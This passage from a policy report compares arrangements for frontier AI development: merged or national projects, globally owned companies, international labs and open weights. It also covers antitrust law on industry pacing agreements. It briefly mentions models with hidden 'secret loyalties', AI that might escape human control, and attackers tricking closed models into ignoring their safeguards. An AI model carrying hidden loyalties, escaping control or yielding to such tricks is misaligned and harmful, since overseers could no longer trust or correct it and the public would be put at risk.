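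Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No Western rival would have the expertise to expose the project's misconduct or find a secret loyalty in its models. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems than competing companies do, since they sell new models quickly because a rival will if they don't. Everyone else could be left with much weaker AI.

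A single project would probably also work very closely with the US government, so neither could easily check the other. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it was a private company with other customers, whereas the head of a national project would have had to defy an employer to do the same.

A government could limit these dangers by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought thinks these measures would be less reliable than competition, because a government can reverse its own policy.

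A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably keep out weaker thieves, which would include most underground groups, but might not stop China.

If each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of having its best model stolen, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. Merging them into one project would reduce the risk of theft if the project's own chance was below 27%, but a successful thief would always get the best model in the West.

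Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident that merging AI projects into one would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because the extra concentration of power would be extreme and the benefits uncertain. It prefers to look for measures that help whether there is one project or several.

That guess relies partly on the belief that governments can fairly easily regulate a race between Western companies. Forethought wrote before the accidents of 2026, after which the US government settled for a voluntary accord that didn't limit the speed of development. If governments can't do better, the case for a merger becomes stronger. But a government too weak to regulate several companies may also be unable to restrain the one very powerful project that a merger would create.

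Companies could join forces without a government. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with and start assisting another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met that description, so the promise gives little assurance.

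### Could investors around the world own it?

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and that people and countries worldwide own shares in them. He thinks the present system is already fairly close to this. For instance, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Google's parent company. He therefore aims partly to discourage governments from replacing this system with something worse.

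In the one-company version, an American "AGI Corp" would sell shares worldwide, including to rival governments, perhaps capping any one country's stake at 20%. The US government could subsidise the company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy those competitors. In the many-company version, the government would not favour any company, and the industry would look much as it does today, but with wider ownership and stronger guarantees for shareholders.

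Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, he expects competition to bring faster progress and lower prices. If AGI might escape human control, a single company becomes more attractive, because it could pause more easily. It could also refuse to sell a harmful product without a competitor selling it instead.

Bostrom prefers either version to nationalisation for several reasons. A nationalised American project would give no ownership or direct influence to the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. It would also need enormous public funding. The state would control everything, whereas a private company and the government could each resist the other. Bostrom points out that Harry Truman, even as vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project until he succeeded Roosevelt. Courts, boards and property law also already exist to govern companies,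 so nobody would have to invent a new institution in a hurry.

Bostrom compares how widely each plan would share the benefits using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal shares in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership in general, so the stock market, though very unequal, would distribute the profits somewhat more evenly.

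Control could be much less equal than ownership. Bostrom's illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and he says founders and other key parties might get the most powerful class. If 90% of the shares had one vote, 9.9% had ten and 0.1% had a thousand, holders of the thousand-vote shares would own 0.1% of the company and cast about 35% of the votes. The dispute that split OpenAI's founders in 2017 was largely about control, so a plan that mainly spreads profits leaves much of the problem unsolved.

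Bostrom also wants to make it hard for the US government to seize the company. AGI Corp could keep data centres and model weights in several countries. Several governments could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of them regularly sent a signed message. The US government could still regulate the company or order it to stop work. But if the company disobeyed, the government might have to seize its data centres, and these protections would make that harder. Keeping weights in more countries would also give thieves more places to attack.

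Foreign shareholders would have less reason to sabotage the company or race against it. Bostrom admits shares would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, because they would still fear that the United States might refuse to sell them the best AI. He hopes owning part of the company would make them somewhat less desperate to win.

### Could countries build it together?

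People who want an international project often take as their model CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954 and still run together. Bostrom accepts that a "CERN for AGI" might share the benefits more fairly than an American project and be easier for other powers to accept. His main worry is theft. Physicists can publish what they find, but an AI project would have to protect its model weights while employing people from many countries, who might have diplomatic immunity. He also doubts that it could keep up with private companies.

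Intelsat, founded in 1964, offers a more commercial model. Its member countries built a global satellite network, and their votes depended largely on how much they invested in and used it. They earned a return on their investment, but the Soviet Union and its allies created a rival, Intersputnik.

An international AI project might have the same problem, because countries and companies could continue their own work alongside it. It would end the race only if every capable country also agreed to close its other projects, and Bostrom considers such an agreement a remote prospect. If the United States and China did agree, they would have done most of the difficult work before the joint laboratory opened. They could then use the same inspectors to enforce a limit on existing companies, without giving the technology to a single organisation.

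### Would it be safer to let everyone have it?

In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) opposes a single AI project. Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentration of power the greatest risk. He thinks AI is more like the printing press than a nuclear weapon. He recalls that in 1501 Pope Alexander VI wanted full control over printing, saying it could spread evil books as well as useful ones, but Naam believes the pope was really protecting the Church's power.

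He also argues that AI is not a natural monopoly. People may struggle to leave an operating system because their software depends on it, but they can switch between language models very easily. With many models, people could use one company's AI to look for faults in another's, and everyone would have the tools to defend their own computers.

In the essay *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict access. He says the fear of runaway AI relies on thought experiments, while a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power.

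Many technology companies make a similar case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers. They argue that a few closed models create a few points of failure, and that outsiders can find and repair flaws in a model they can inspect. They also want start-ups and researchers to have more compute, and ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

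The open letter supporting open AI models had 25 signatories when it appeared on 24 July, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By 3 August it had more than 270, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the signatories wanted to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open models.

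Some of the letter's supporters had money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that open models could lead more people to use AI and so increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. OpenAI and Google could support the letter without giving up much, since it doesn't ask any company to publish its best model.

The attack on Hugging Face gives their argument some support. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026), Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because the closed ones restricted cybersecurity work. A company could solve this without publishing its weights by giving approved defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But a small organisation under attack may not have time to apply.

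### The misuse objection

The Microsoft letter concedes that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. OpenAI could not have shut down the models most responsible for the Hugging Face attack if anyone had been able to download them.

Wide access also lets more people try to do harm. Suppose that ten people with murderous plans can run a published model, and that each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If people could use the model only through companies that blocked nine of the ten, the chance would be 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a model that is safe in almost everybody's hands might still be too dangerous to publish.

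Giving defenders the same model as attackers helps most when defenders can act faster. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, but after somebody releases a new virus, scientists need months at best to develop, make and distribute a vaccine. Naam's case is therefore stronger for hacking than for biological weapons. He still expects more intrusions in the near term, but thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He also says many attackers already use closed models, which they trick into ignoring their safeguards.

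Naam answers the general objection by saying that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed remedies increase the risk of totalitarianism. A reader of his shorter essay objected by asking him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". The two sides mainly disagree about whether AI is more like those weapons or the printing press.

Naam says he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". That condition is about loss of control. A model that helped a terrorist kill millions of people might not meet it, because the model would not have acted by itself. Evidence of an extinction risk could also come too late, since people might already have similar models on thousands of computers. Naam could reply that a monopoly on powerful AI would be equally hard to undo.

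Having several closed companies would avoid both irreversible steps, at least for a while. Naam considers competition between closed developers much less risky than a single laboratory, and sees open weights as added protection. So the first of the five arrangements could give him part of what he wants, as long as the common rules didn't drive out most of the competitors.

### How the five arrangements compare

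| Arrangement | Pressure to race | Security against theft | Concentration of power | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies under common rules | Lower, if the rules limit speed and somebody enforces them | Several targets, but the rules can set a minimum standard | Moderate, because companies can check one another | Needs a law or an enforceable agreement |
| One merged or national project | Little within the West, unclear with China | Probably good against weaker thieves | Very high | Possible in an emergency, but expensive and disruptive |
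| An international project | Low only if countries close their other projects | Difficult with staff from many countries | Governments share control, but one organisation has the technology | Remote |
| Companies open to world investors | High with many companies, lower with one | Similar to today, or worse if weights are in many countries | Profits are widely spread, but control may not be | Good for many companies, harder for one |
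| Wide distribution through open weights | Low only if everyone publishes everything at once | None, because anyone can copy the model | Lowest, though owners of large data centres keep an advantage | Already happening, some months behind the frontier |

Merging the leading companies into one project would probably do the most to keep a model away from an underground group, and releasing model weights openly would do the least. But an underground group is the developer least likely to overtake those companies. A government that merged them mainly to stop such a group would accept a very large concentration of power to remove a fairly small risk.

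Several companies under common rules would be second best on some of these tests, but would leave more choices open. A government could later merge the companies or let them publish their models. It might not be able to break up a project that already controlled powerful AI, and it couldn't recall published weights. But the arrangement fails if the rules are weak, because the companies would then race much as they do now.

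### Would common rules create a cartel?

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, usually to keep prices high. The American Conservative accuses Amodei of trying to create one by asking the industry to "pace the frontier". The article argues that newcomers could not afford to comply with the proposed rules, while the leaders could spend less on research without worrying about being overtaken. An agreement with China would also restrain the cheap open models that compete with the leaders' models.

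The article compares the plan with two episodes from American history. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high. Earlier, railway companies had lobbied for rules that made them publish their rates, which stopped members of their cartels from secretly offering discounts. Amodei likewise wants companies to open their records so that others can verify their safety commitments.

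Critics in government and industry share the suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

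Supporters of common rules reply that competition penalises caution, and that a rule for every company removes the penalty. Gan's model supports this reply but also gives the critics some support. Its common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, after allowing for the risk that a catastrophe destroys them all, so a profit-seeking cartel would choose the same rule. The labs gain mainly because they are more likely to survive, which would benefit everyone else too. But the model contains no prices or customer demand, so it can't show whether customers would be better off. Gan thinks the law should distinguish limits on research speed from agreements about prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

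A rule's effect on newcomers depends on its design. A $10 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $100 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $100 billion. By contrast, a limit on the most capable models slows the leaders first, while a company a year behind can continue at full speed until it reaches the limit. Exempting small firms from audits would help them, but it would not prove that a plan was innocent, since Swope also wanted to exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees.

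Like the railways, AI companies that agree to go slowly need to see whether the others are cheating. But the railways cheated by giving secret discounts, which helped customers and endangered nobody, whereas a secret burst of AI research could increase the risk to everyone.

A voluntary slowdown would also be a poor way for the leading companies to exploit customers if other developers didn't join, because many users could switch within months to Chinese or open models that had caught up. The accusation that the leaders are forming a cartel is strongest when they also want the government to restrict those alternatives, or to impose costs that only the leaders can afford.

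### What does antitrust law allow?

The main American law against cartels is the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, an approach lawyers call the rule of reason. Companies take the law seriously partly because customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

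Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an opponent could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or delay innovation. Good intentions might not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that only Congress could make exceptions.

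Competitors can cooperate on safety in many ways without slowing down. Felstead lists joint testing, warnings about accidents, shared safety methods and pooled computing for safety research. Companies already do some of this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold, which carries much more legal risk.

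| What AI companies might do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and security flaws | Usually allowed |
| Test each other's models or write safety standards | Often allowed, if they don't use the work to exclude competitors |
| Jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally protected, even if it would hurt rivals |
| Obey a speed limit in federal law | Allowed |
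| Agree privately to slow research or delay models | Serious risk of breaking the law |
| Agree on prices or divide up customers | Illegal |

The clearest official guidance dates from 2014, when the FTC and the Department of Justice announced that companies could generally share technical information about cybersecurity threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI accidents, but notes that it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

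Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, gives partial protection to joint research and to organisations that set standards. Courts must judge such work by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in advance face only ordinary damages if they lose a case. But the protection generally doesn't extend to agreements that restrict members' own research outside the joint project, as a pacing agreement would.

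Officials have been more open to safety talks than to an antitrust exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the dispute suggests. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver and said OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

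These assurances mostly concern safety work. It is harder to say whether companies may agree to slow down. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether such coordination needed special protection.

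Even public statements can carry legal risk. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public remarks. The consumers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because several chief executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to act on it.

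The safest legal route is a law that limits every company. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has protected businesses that campaign together for legislation, in a case about railways that wanted laws to hold back the trucking industry. That protection applies even when the businesses want to hurt their competitors, so companies that campaign legally for a limit could still be acting like a cartel. But unlike a private agreement, a public law at least lets newcomers and customers argue against the limit before it takes effect, and lets voters replace the politicians who set it.

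To create a single company, a government would have to go beyond permitting cooperation and, in Bostrom's one-company version, let AGI Corp buy its competitors. Antitrust agencies are normally meant to prevent such acquisitions, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in allowing them. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a senior White House economic official, said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).
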